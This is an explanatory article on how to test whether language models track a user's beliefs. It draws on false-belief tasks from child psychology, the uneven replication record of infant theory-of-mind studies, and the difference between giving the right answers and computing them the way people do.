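# What evidence would show that a language model tracks its user's mental states

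## User models, false beliefs and language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wishes and intentions, to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Child psychologists then began to ask when children develop one, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers now ask whether language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have one. For an assistant, the practical form of this ability is mental-state tracking, which means keeping a record of what a particular person believes, knows or wants and updating it when that person's information changes. This is hard to test because an assistant can often give the right reply without keeping such a record.

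### One reply, two ways to produce it

Suppose a user tells an assistant in a shared workspace that she left the budget in the Drafts folder, then goes into a meeting. While she is away, a colleague moves the file to the Final folder, and a log that the assistant can read shows the move. When she returns, she writes that she will open the budget and correct two figures. A good reply mentions that the budget is now in Final.

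The assistant could produce this reply by tracking her belief that the file is still in Drafts, where she last saw it. She was absent during the move and nobody has told her about it, so she will look there. The assistant could also use a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer in a given test without representing anyone's mental state. Here, the rule would be to name the new folder whenever the log shows that a file has moved and the user mentions that file. Both methods produce the same reply, so a reader can't tell from the reply alone which one the assistant used.

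Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use the example of a robot to show that a system can pass a test without having the ability being tested. In the mirror test, an animal with a red mark on its forehead shows that it recognises itself if it touches its own forehead and not the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot, but the engineer would learn nothing about self-recognition in robots or animals. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about language models to two different claims, that a model gives the answers people give and that it computes them the way people do.

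One way to test this is to change the situation so that the heuristic fails but the person's mental state can still be inferred. Performance is robust if the model's answers stay correct and shallow if they don't. In each row below, the user sends the same message about correcting two figures.

| What happened before her message | Where she thinks the budget is | Reply if the assistant tracks her belief | Reply if it follows the rule |
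|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague moved it to Final while she was away | Drafts (false) | Mentions the move | Mentions the move |
| She moved it to Final herself, from her phone | Final (true) | No notice | Mentions the move |
| A colleague moved it to Final and then back to Drafts while she was away | Drafts (true) | No notice | Mentions a move |
| The log was off, but a colleague wrote to the assistant that the budget is now in Final | Drafts (false) | Mentions the move | No notice |

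Her belief must stay inferable because, if the colleague had emailed the whole team about the move, she might or might not have read the email during the meeting, and a wrong guess by the assistant would prove little. An engineer could also patch the rule so that it doesn't mention moves the user made herself, and the patched rule would get the second row right. Robustness tests can therefore rule out only the heuristics that somebody thought to break. With enough patches, though, the rule would amount to an up-to-date list of what each person has seen, and it would be hard to say how it differs from tracking.

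Mistaken requests are common in real use. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted to it in only 19.1% of those cases. In one example, a user sees an error message about a missing Python package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error.

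A system that notices a false belief must still decide what to do about it. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated homes in which a robot should correct a person's belief only when the belief gets in the way. In one, a man called David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot should stay silent until he looks for the apple and cannot find it, and then fetch it from the refrigerator. A robot that reported every change would fail here by talking too much. Silence is also ambiguous, because a silent system may have judged the false belief harmless or missed it.

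### What a user model contains

The idea of a user model predates today's language models. *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1988) sorts the contents of a user model into goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes, and knowledge or belief. Wahlster objected to definitions that count any information about a user as a user model in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (1988). If Mr Jones asks a company database for his bonus, the database holds a fact about him but doesn't need a user model to answer.

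Wahlster wanted explicit assumptions about the user and a component that adds, updates and deletes them. If a student using a geography tutoring program thinks San Francisco is the capital of California, the program should store that belief, remove it once the student accepts the correction, and add the belief that Sacramento is the capital when the student learns the right answer. The student's earlier statements stay in the record of the conversation, and only the entry for the student's current belief has to change.

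A language model has no separate module where an engineer can look up such entries, so the term needs a wider sense here. A user model is whatever the language model represents about the person it is talking to, and this can be wrong. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that researchers should look for who the language model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is.

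This broad definition covers both lasting traits and momentary states, which a test has to keep apart. Traits such as age, education or expertise hold for a whole conversation and usually much longer, while what the user has seen, believes or wants can change from one message to the next. Ruan and colleagues make this distinction between a user's profile and the belief behind a particular request. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a dialogue system with a similar division. The system updates its estimate of the user's current state from turn to turn and keeps concrete personal content in a separate memory.

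Evidence that a model represents a user's traits does not show that it tracks the user's mental states. A model could represent a user's gender, education and home continent, which are among the 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues study, and still give her no information about the budget. A model can also use traits to guess beliefs. Beginners often blame a missing package for an error, so a model that has classified the user as a beginner can guess that the user believes this without tracking what the user has seen. A test of tracking should hold the trait fixed and vary the user's information.

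### The Sally-Anne task

In a false-belief task, someone's belief differs from the facts, and the subject must predict what that person will think or do. Psychologists needed such a test because, when a person's belief is true, a child who knows where an object is can say where that person will look without thinking about the person at all. When the belief is false, a child who just reports the facts will get the answer wrong.

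Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used the best-known version of the false-belief test. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell them apart. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, because a child who hasn't followed the story could pass or fail the test by accident. In a second trial, the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket, so the child has three places to point to.

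All the children answered the control questions correctly. Of 27 typically developing children, with a mean age of four years and five months, 23 passed the belief question on both trials. Of 20 autistic children, 16 failed both times by pointing to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) notes that researchers increasingly doubt this conclusion, partly because it relies on explicit prompts.

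The true-belief control is a matched version of the false-belief task in which the person's belief is correct. Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box. A child who always names the first hiding place passes the original task but fails the control. Psychologists originally used the control to check that three-year-olds who fail the false-belief version can follow the story, and three-year-olds typically pass it.

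Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, review studies in which children from four to about seven pass the false-belief task but fail the true-belief control. Children pass both only between eight and ten. One explanation is that younger children use a "perceptual access" heuristic, assuming that a person who has seen everything will act correctly and that anyone else will make a mistake. In many true-belief stories the character leaves the room at some point, so a child following this rule would wrongly predict a mistake. The other explanation is that the question is so easy that a six-year-old suspects a trick. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür ran seven experiments to separate the two. The failures disappeared in a non-verbal version and, under some conditions, when the experimenter announced beforehand that some questions were meant for much younger children. This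 favours the second explanation, since an announcement should not give children a concept they lack.

### When children pass the verbal version

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983 with the story of Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in each of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

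Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions. Their age curve for judgements about another person's belief starts at 30 months, when children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time. Each further year multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.94, so at 56 months the odds were 2.94 to 1, or 74.6% correct. Children scored below chance up to about 41 months and above it from about 48 months. Guessing would give 50%, so the youngest children were making a consistent error, naming the place where the object really was.

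Children did better with some changes to the task, such as presenting the move as a deliberate trick on the character or having the object gone by the time of the question. These changes helped by a similar amount at all ages, so the age trend remained. It made no significant difference whether children were asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief changes in these years, and that hard tests don't fully explain the early failures.

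A weakness in the data, however, is that the child had only two options in 98% of the conditions. With two boxes, a child can pick the right one without knowing what Maxi believes, by reasoning that Maxi will get it wrong and so will not go where the chocolate is. William Fabricius and colleagues added a third box, and Medical Xpress (2021) reports that young children then chose the original box half the time and the irrelevant one the other half. The 1985 results fit this poorly, since 23 of 27 children passed both trials although the second offered three places. The age at which children give the right answer is well established, but it is less well established what the youngest successful children understand.

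### What a language model computes

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A researcher can give a model the Sally-Anne story followed by "Sally will look for her marble in the" and compare the probabilities of "basket" and "box", or let the model write an answer and score that. Holmov and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about the user and read the probabilities of the option letters. They rotate the order of the options and average the results, because the order alone can shift a model's answer.

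The network computes these probabilities from the text through intermediate numbers called activations. Each layer of a mid-sized model produces a few thousand activations for each token. A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two small models in which probes separately recovered what a story's protagonist believed and what was actually true.

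Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. The reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next tokens, so a model can note who was in the room at each point and use the note later, which can improve the final reply. Ruan and colleagues compared a plain request for help with an instruction to infer the user's belief and profile first and use them in the solution. The instruction raised the average solution score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol by 13 points, but a user would want the model to consider their beliefs without being told to. Gurney and colleagues call this spontaneous theory of mind, and call it prompted when the model is instructed to do it.

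*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on forty newly written false-belief tasks, and that the earlier GPT-3.5 often failed when a standard story was slightly changed. In that story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief, which is shallow performance in the sense defined above. Newer models do much better, and the open question now is how they pass. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) list the candidates as circuitry specialised for reasoning about other minds, memorised story patterns, and more general computations.

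### Why infants are a useful precedent

Infant researchers have spent two decades on the same problem. Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists infer what they expect from where and how long they look. Since 2005, some have read such measures as signs that infants understand false beliefs years before they could pass the Sally-Anne task. Critics replied that an infant might follow a simpler rule. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) cites the suggestion that infants expect people to go where they last saw something, and it also reports many failures to repeat the original findings. The dispute forced researchers to state which rule could explain a result, design a condition in which that rule would fail, and run the experiment again in other laboratories. Testers of language models need to do the same.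 Infants have no language, which limits how researchers can test them but rules out a remembered answer. A language model can take the test in words, but it has probably read the Sally-Anne story, its variants and the correct answers during training.

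## What infant studies found and which results were repeated

Three-year-olds may fail the Sally-Anne task because of task demands, which are the things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as following a story or holding back an obvious answer. If so, even younger children might pass a test that doesn't use words. Between 2005 and 2009, three research groups reported that younger children passed such tests. Other laboratories have since repeated all three experiments and found much weaker results.

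### Looking longer at a surprising reach

In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) used looking time to infer what infants expected, on the assumption that infants look longer at events that violate their expectations. They tested 56 infants with a mean age of 15 months and 7 days, and excluded 14 others, mostly for inattention, fussiness or extremely long looking.

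Each infant faced a small stage with a toy slice of watermelon between a yellow box and a green box. In the first familiarisation trial, a woman opened doors in the back wall, played with the toy for a few seconds and hid it in the green box. In the next two trials, she reached into the green box, as if to grasp the toy, and paused. The infant then saw one of four events, which left the woman with a true or a false belief about where the toy was.

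| What the infant saw | Where the toy is | Where she thinks it is | Reach that infants looked at longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches the yellow box slide towards the green box and back | Green | Green (true) | Into yellow |
| She watches the toy move from green to yellow | Yellow | Yellow (true) | Into green |
| The toy moves from green to yellow while she cannot see | Yellow | Green (false) | Into yellow |
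| She watches the toy move to yellow, then shuts the opening, and the toy returns to green | Green | Yellow (false) | Into green |

In the single test trial, the woman reached into one of the boxes and held still until the infant looked away. Seven infants saw each combination of event and reach. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not have expected the toy. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments (F(1, 48) = 31.24). The difference also appeared in the false-belief conditions alone (F(1, 24) = 16.69).

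Together, the four conditions rule out several simple expectations that infants might have had. An infant who thought the woman would go to the toy's real location would show the opposite pattern in both false-belief conditions. An infant who thought she would repeat her earlier reach into the green box would expect that reach even when she believed the toy was in the yellow one. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds already have a rudimentary, implicit theory of mind that includes false beliefs. They acknowledged that infants might simply have learned that people search where they last saw an object, but thought this less likely, partly because infants in their other experiments had predicted a search even when the actor had to infer where the toy was.

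Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, tried to repeat the finding so that they could build on it. They showed infants aged 17 to 20 months the event in which the toy changes boxes without the experimenter seeing. Each infant then saw the experimenter reach once to where she had left the toy and once to where it really was. The 43 infants in the first experiment looked for 21.0 seconds at the reach that fitted her false belief and 18.3 seconds at the reach that contradicted it. This difference was opposite to the prediction and not significant. If the effect had been as large as in 2005, when the two groups differed by an estimated 1.4 standard deviations, this sample would have had a 99% chance of detecting it.

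Powell and colleagues then asked Onishi and Baillargeon for advice and changed the procedure. They replaced the curtain that had hidden the experimenter with doors, to make it clearer that she could not see the toy being moved. They also had a second person move the toy in full view, because infants who saw it move by itself might have assumed that the experimenter knew it could do so. With these changes, 79 infants looked for 18.1 seconds at the reach that fitted the false belief and 16.5 seconds at the other. On the first test trial alone, the measure used in the original study, the times were 17.6 and 17.4 seconds.

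These infants may have realised that the experimenter had missed the move without forming any expectation about where she would reach. Powell and colleagues favour this reading and cite several other studies in which infants expected a well-informed person to reach for the object but had no specific expectation about a mistaken person. However, they did not run a true-belief condition themselves, so they cannot show that infants would have predicted even a well-informed person's reach in their staging.

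### Looking ahead of the action

Researchers can infer from looking time that an event surprised an infant, but not what the infant expected instead. *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) points out that the infants in the 2005 study might have thought only that the woman did not know where the toy was. Young children tend to expect an ignorant person to choose wrongly, so the infants would have looked longer when she reached into the right box, even if they had no idea where she thought the toy was.

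Southgate and colleagues therefore measured anticipatory looking, in which a viewer looks ahead of time to where a person should act. Two-year-olds watched videos of an actor behind a panel with two windows and a box in front of each. A puppet bear put a ball into one of the boxes, both windows lit up with a chime, and the actor reached through the window by that box. The children saw this sequence in two familiarisation trials, with the ball once on the left and once on the right. The researchers analysed only children who looked at the correct window in advance on the second trial, since only they had shown any sign of predicting what the actor would do.

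In the test, a phone rang and the actor turned away. The bear took the ball out of the scene while she was not looking. This made both boxes wrong, so an ignorant person might try either, and it left no ball to attract the child's eyes. There were two versions:

- **Seen move** (false belief 1, or FB1, in the literature): the actor watches the bear move the ball from the left box to the right one. After she turns away, the bear takes it from the right box and leaves. She should think it is on the right.
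- **Unseen move** (FB2): the bear puts the ball in the left box and the actor turns away. Only then does the bear move it to the right box, take it out again and leave. She should think it is on the left.

Of 20 children with a mean age of 25 months, 17 looked first at the window that fitted the actor's belief. The children also looked at that window for about twice as long as the other, 956 milliseconds against 496. The researchers excluded 16 other children, 11 of them because they had not correctly anticipated the actor's action during familiarisation. The researchers ran no true-belief control, because an actor who knows that the ball has gone has no reason to open either window.

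The result became one of the main pieces of evidence for two-systems theory, which distinguishes an early, fast and limited system for tracking others from a later, flexible one for reasoning about beliefs. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) tried twice to repeat the result with newly filmed videos. They used the unseen-move version because it is closer to the classic task. Their first experiment tested 48 two- and three-year-olds in Salzburg, 27 of whom did not anticipate correctly during familiarisation. Of the 20 children they could analyse, seven looked first at the correct window.

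Schuwerk and colleagues preregistered their second experiment. They wanted 50 usable toddlers but stopped after testing 78, because only 17 had met the criteria and they would have had to test about 230 to reach 50. Six of the 17 looked first at the correct window, and the group looked longer at the wrong one. Adults did better, with 36 of 54 correct, but more than half of the adults tested had to be excluded. The actor in these videos waited 3.75 seconds after the start of the signal before acting, a second longer than in the original, partly because the 2007 article's description did not match its own videos. Schuwerk and colleagues thought the longer wait probably did not explain the failure, but they could not rule it out.

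Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), whose team included Southgate and Csibra, removed most such doubts in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They registered their analysis in advance and showed the original videos to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, replacing only the phone's ring with a bell because toddlers in 2019 might not recognise the old ringtone. They excluded 70 children for inattention, procedural errors or not looking at either side. Of the remaining 90, 49 (54%) anticipated correctly in familiarisation, which is close to chance. In the false-belief test, 22 of those 49 looked first to the correct side.

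| Study | Children tested | Children analysed | Correct first looks, seen move | Correct first looks, unseen move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2007 | 36 | 20 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Salzburg, new videos, 2018 | 48 | 20 | not run | 7 of 20 |
| Munich and Salzburg, new videos, 2018 | 78 | 17 | not run | 6 of 17 |
| Copenhagen and Budapest, original videos, 2021 | 160 | 49 | 15 of 31 | 7 of 18 |

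Kampis and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the 2007 effect as evidence of false-belief attribution at this age. They were just as firm that their own result does not show that children this age lack the ability. The children failed to look ahead even when the actor had watched everything, so the videos did not elicit the behaviour the test depends on. Half of children who look at random would also pass the entry check, so the original sample may have included some of them. A test of a language model needs a similar check. If the model cannot correctly answer questions about where an object is or who was present, a wrong answer about a character's belief reveals little about belief tracking.

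Schuwerk and colleagues describe a positive result from Wang and Leslie, who showed the original material to somewhat older children, about three years old on average. Of the 27 children, 19 looked first at the correct window, but the study used different exclusion rules and the result was significant only in a one-tailed test. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, lists three repetitions, including the one by Kampis and colleagues, all as failures.

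Across the repetitions, children have done better on the seen-move trial than on the unseen-move trial, probably because of where the ball was last. In both trials, it leaves the scene from the right-hand box. A child who just looks at the ball's last location is therefore correct on the seen-move trial, where the actor also thinks the ball is on the right, but wrong on the unseen-move trial. A child who looks to the right again because the ball was there in the second familiarisation trial would produce the same pattern.

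In the original study, eight of ten children passed the unseen-move trial, which was the best argument against such explanations. In the three repetitions in the table, only 20 of 55 passed. Kampis and colleagues found no significant difference between the two trials in first looks, but did find one in looking time. On average, children spent 54% of their window-looking time on the correct window in the seen-move trial and 33% in the unseen-move trial. *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* reports a similar tendency in younger children. In a false-belief test where the ball changed boxes out of the actor's sight, seven of 22 looked first at the place where she had last seen it. The better results on the seen-move trial therefore give little support to belief tracking. A story written for a language model has the same flaw if the character's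 false belief matches the last location mentioned in the text.

### Helping a mistaken adult

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) used a task in which infants had to choose what to do, because looking is a passive response. A man put a toy caterpillar into one of two boxes. A second experimenter moved it to the other box and locked both, either while the man watched or while he was out of the room. The man then tried and failed to open the box where he had put the toy, and looked puzzled. The infant, who had learned how to unlock the boxes, could help him.

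If he had seen the move (the true-belief condition), he knew the box was empty and must have wanted to open it for some other reason, so the infant could help by opening it. If he had missed the move (the false-belief condition), he presumably wanted the toy, so the infant could help by fetching it from the other box. Among 18-month-olds, 21 of 25 opened the box he had tugged in the true-belief condition, and 18 of 25 went to the toy in the false-belief condition. Among 16-month-olds, 20 of 25 went to the toy in the false-belief condition, but they split almost evenly in the true-belief condition, with 14 of 25 choosing the box he had tugged. The analysis excludes another 18 infants in the older group and 26 in the younger group who never helped.

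Powell and colleagues repeated the false-belief half of this experiment with 94 infants of about 18 months. Fifty-nine (63%) went to the box with the toy, significantly more than half. This agrees with the original result, but an infant may go to the toy simply because toys are attractive. Only the true-belief control can show whether the adult's information matters, and Powell and colleagues did not run it. They cite a repetition by Fizke and colleagues in which fewer than half of the infants went to the toy when the adult knew where it was. In another, by Priewasser and colleagues, slightly more than half did, but still fewer than when the adult was wrong about where it was.

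Priewasser and colleagues also added a third box that was always empty. When an adult who had not seen the toy being moved pulled at this box, infants still took him to be looking for the toy. Infants who were tracking his belief should have reasoned that he thought the toy was elsewhere and wanted this box for some other reason. But a pull on any box could look like a search for the toy to an infant who understood only that the adult had lost track of it. The helping results have held up better than the looking results, but they may reflect only an understanding that the adult didn't know where the toy was.

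Powell and colleagues had a clearer success with a test that requires only this simpler understanding. An experimenter left a toy in a container and went out, and a confederate moved it. In half the trials, the experimenter watched the move from the doorway. Sixteen two-year-olds pointed to the toy's new place or told him about it an average of 2.16 times per trial when he had missed the move, and 0.97 times when he had seen it. The result repeats a finding by Knudsen and Liszkowski, and the experiment includes the true-belief control that the helping experiment lacked.

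### The 2018 exchange

In 2018 the journal *Cognitive Development* published several failed or partial repetitions, along with a commentary by Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate, one author from each of the three original studies. Baillargeon had long argued that infants can reason about other people's mental states, and her review with Scott and Bian (2016) describes infants as expecting people to act consistently with those states, including false beliefs. In the commentary, the three researchers looked to the methods to explain the failures. Many of the repetitions had departed from the original procedures, and the anticipatory-looking videos may not reliably lead children to predict an action, so a toddler could understand the actor's belief and still look at the wrong window.

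Diane Poulin-Dubois and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Do infants understand false beliefs? We don't know yet*. They accepted some of the methodological points but thought the commentary underestimated the scale of the problem. In their view, the evidence did not yet show whether infants have a rich theory of mind, and they looked to collaborative studies to settle the question.

Later work has supported the commentary's point about prediction more than its point about procedure. Kampis and colleagues used the original videos and still did not get the original result, so unfaithful copying cannot be the whole explanation. They also confirmed that many children do not look ahead in these videos. Powell and colleagues also failed to replicate, despite taking advice from the original authors. Schuwerk and colleagues object more broadly to explaining failures by small differences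 in staging, because if any such difference can excuse a failure, no result can count against the theory. Defenders of a language model can excuse its failure on a reworded story in the same way. They would do better to say in advance which changes should affect performance.

### The ManyBabies 2 study

Members of both camps, including Baillargeon and Hannes Rakoczy, who co-wrote the reply, then took part in a joint project called ManyBabies 2. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. According to *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), the journal *Child Development* had accepted the plan in principle before the results were known, and the completed article was under review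 in 2025.

The study tested whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is than when the agent doesn't. It did not test false belief. The distinction between knowledge and ignorance is more basic, because a person can be ignorant of an object's location without having a mistaken idea of where it is. The researchers first ran pilot studies to check that their new scenes led viewers to predict actions when only the agent's goal mattered. Both adults and toddlers made these predictions.

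In the main study, adults' looks distinguished knowledge from ignorance, but toddlers' looks did not do so in the way the researchers had predicted. This result is harder to dismiss than the earlier failures because toddlers had anticipated actions in the pilot studies. It also fits poorly with the weaker view that infants track ignorance but not false belief. Yet the two-year-olds in Powell and colleagues' experiment treated an uninformed adult differently when the children could point or speak, so toddlers may have an understanding that does not show up in where they look first. The ManyBabies 2 paper leaves open whether its toddlers lacked this understanding or had it but did not show it.

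### Pupils and misremembered objects

Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, tested a different account of the early successes, in which infants remember best what they have seen together with someone else. If an object moves while the other person cannot see it, the infant might still remember it in the old place. The infant's memory would then match the other person's false belief, and the infant could predict a mistaken search without keeping that person's view separate from their own. Researchers call this an altercentric bias, a bias towards another person's view.

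The researchers showed animated videos to 97 infants of about nine months and 79 of about 18 months. An object rolled into one hiding place and then into another, and an agent either watched the second move or had her view blocked by a curtain. In one block of trials, the object then came out either from the second place or, impossibly, from the first. The researchers measured how much the infants' pupils widened, a sign of surprise.

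In the false-belief condition, where the agent had missed the move, nine-month-olds' pupils widened by about 1.5% when the object came out of its real location and 0.1% when it came out of the old one. They seemed to have expected it where she had last seen it. The Bayes factor was about 16, meaning the data were about 16 times more likely if there was a real difference than if there was none. In the control condition, where she had seen the move, nine-month-olds showed only brief surprise when the object came out of the empty location. The false-belief pattern was reversed at 18 months. Pupils widened more when the object came out of the empty location, but only for part of the time after it appeared, and there was no difference over the full five seconds.

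In a second block, the agent reached for the object. If the memory error helps infants predict actions, nine-month-olds should have been surprised when an agent with a false belief reached to the object's real location, but their pupils showed no sign of this surprise. The size of an infant's memory error also did not predict the response in this block. Before the agent reached, 18-month-olds looked more towards the object's real location whether or not she had seen it move there. The study therefore supports the claim that young infants' memory is biased towards what another person saw, but not the claim that this bias lets them predict what a mistaken person will do.

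### Where the infant evidence stands

The experiment by Southgate and colleagues no longer supports the claim that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs, as two of its three authors have said in print. It is fairly well established that when toddlers can help or inform someone, they respond differently if that person has missed an event, although the clearest repetition included only 16 children of the age originally tested.

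Researchers still disagree about whether younger infants track anything as specific as a false belief, and positive results continue to appear. In *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021) used another laboratory's stimuli and repeated its finding that seven-month-olds look differently at an agent with a false belief and one with a true belief, but they found no such difference in six-month-olds. *Seeing the World From Others’ Perspective* reports that another person's belief affected how 14-month-olds searched a box by hand. However, an effect on the infant's own search could come from the kind of altercentric bias that Tebbe and colleagues describe, in which the infant keeps no separate record of what the other person believes.

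*Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* raises a related doubt about the 2005 experiment. The study used a similar stage and boxes, but a second person replaced the first before the test and did the reaching. The infants applied the first person's belief to the second. Mental-state tracking, as defined earlier, requires a separate record for each person, and an infant who applies one person's belief to someone else may not have separate records.

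Powell and colleagues tested older infants with only one of the four original events, so we still don't know how a large group of 15-month-olds would respond to all four. ManyBabies 2 produced scenes that toddlers watch while looking ahead to what happens next, but it has not yet used them to compare true with false beliefs.

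## Deciding which kind of tracking the test should show

Even if every infant experiment had replicated, psychologists would still disagree about what infants understand. An infant who expects a woman to reach into the box where she last saw a toy might be reasoning about her belief, keeping a simpler record of where she saw the toy, or following a rule about how people search. A researcher has to decide which of these the test should show before designing it, because a control that rules out the search rule may not distinguish keeping the record from reasoning about a belief.

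### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues use multiplication to separate two claims about a language model. One is that it gives the same product as a person for any two numbers, and the other is that it has learned the procedure people use to multiply. A model that looked up every product in a stored table could give the same answers without having learned the procedure, although people also use memorised tables for some products.

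We can make the same two claims about theory of mind. Answer-matching means that when a model is told what someone did, it attributes the same mental states to that person as people would. Computation-matching means that it infers mental states from actions in the same way people do. In the mirror test, a robot that raises its arm whenever it senses a red dot gives the same answer as a child but computes it differently.

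Hu and colleagues add the still stronger claim that the shared computation is a theory, by which they mean a model of how mental states cause actions. On their account, people run this model backwards to infer mental states from actions. Psychologists have not settled whether people do this. People may instead imagine what they would do themselves, or infer a mental state directly from visible features, such as a movement. If so, a language model that used a theory would not be inferring mental states the way people do.

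Researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly report that the models' answers match people's, while critics alter the stories to show that the models compute their answers differently. Kosinski found that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on false-belief tasks. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it in people. As with the robot, both could be false, because the tasks could measure theory of mind in people while a model without it passes them by a different computation.

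The claim a tester needs to support depends on the test's purpose. A company that wants an assistant to warn users about moved files needs evidence that the assistant answers correctly in the situations its users will meet. Predicting what the assistant will do in untested situations also requires evidence about how it computes its answers, because correct answers in tested cases could come from a method that fails elsewhere, as a multiplication table does for numbers that aren't in it.

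### Three accounts of the infant results

Infant researchers disagree about what computation would explain why infants seemed to pass wordless tests in their second year, even though children fail verbal ones until about age four.

On the early-understanding account, infants already have the concept of belief, and children fail verbal tests because of task demands. Baillargeon, Scott and He conclude in *False-belief understanding in infants* (2010) that infants in their second year can attribute false beliefs about where something is and what it is. Leslie holds a related view, in which an innate mechanism produces candidate beliefs and a later-developing process selects the right one. If the early-understanding account is right, infants should be able to track any belief they could hold themselves, provided the test is simple enough.

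Perner and Ruffman suggested that infants follow behaviour rules, such as "people look for things where they last saw them", and do not attribute beliefs at all. In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, Apperly and Butterfill work out what would count against this account. If infants learn the rules from experience, they should do well with common sequences, such as turning towards an object and approaching it, and badly with rare ones, such as turning towards it and moving away. Innate rules would not have this weakness. But whether learned or innate, the rules only link one behaviour to another and do not represent what the other person sees or believes, so that person's view should not interfere with the infant's own.

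Adults do show such interference. Apperly and Butterfill describe an experiment by Samson and colleagues in which adults judged how many objects they could see in a scene that included a computer-generated figure. The adults were slower when the figure could see fewer objects than they could, even in a block of 52 trials when they were never asked about the figure's view. The memory error that Tebbe and colleagues found in nine-month-olds looks like similar interference. Behaviour rules therefore can't be the whole explanation, though infants may still rely on them in some tests.

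Two-systems theory falls between these accounts. On this view, an early system tracks something simpler than belief and stays in use in adults, while a later one takes effort and develops along with language and self-control.

There is good evidence that language matters for verbal false-belief tests. de Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 children aged three to five over several months, partly on sentences that report a mistake. In tests of this kind, children hear that a woman said she found her slipper when it was really a mouse. Asked what she said she had found, three-year-olds answer "mouse". At the start of the study, vocabulary, the ability to hold back a response and understanding of such sentences all contributed to false-belief performance. By the last session, understanding the sentences made the main direct contribution, so holding back the obvious answer is unlikely to be the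 only obstacle. However, someone who thinks children understand false beliefs early can reply that language is itself a task demand.

Two-systems theory also predicts that the early ability should persist after children begin to pass verbal tests. *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children’s Sensitivity to False Beliefs* (Huang and Liu, 2024) tested this in 58 children aged five and six. When a character had a false belief, the children tended to look at where the object really was, and telling them what the character could see reduced this tendency only slightly. This is weak support for a system that is supposed to work automatically throughout life.

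### How registration works

Apperly and Butterfill modelled their theory on research into number. Fourteen-month-olds who see two or three objects go into a box tend to search it two or three times, but after seeing four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults who are prevented from counting have a similar limit of three or four. Nothing about numbers makes three special, so the limit suggests that infants and adults share a particular mechanism. Apperly and Butterfill expected an efficient system for tracking beliefs to have a signature limit too.

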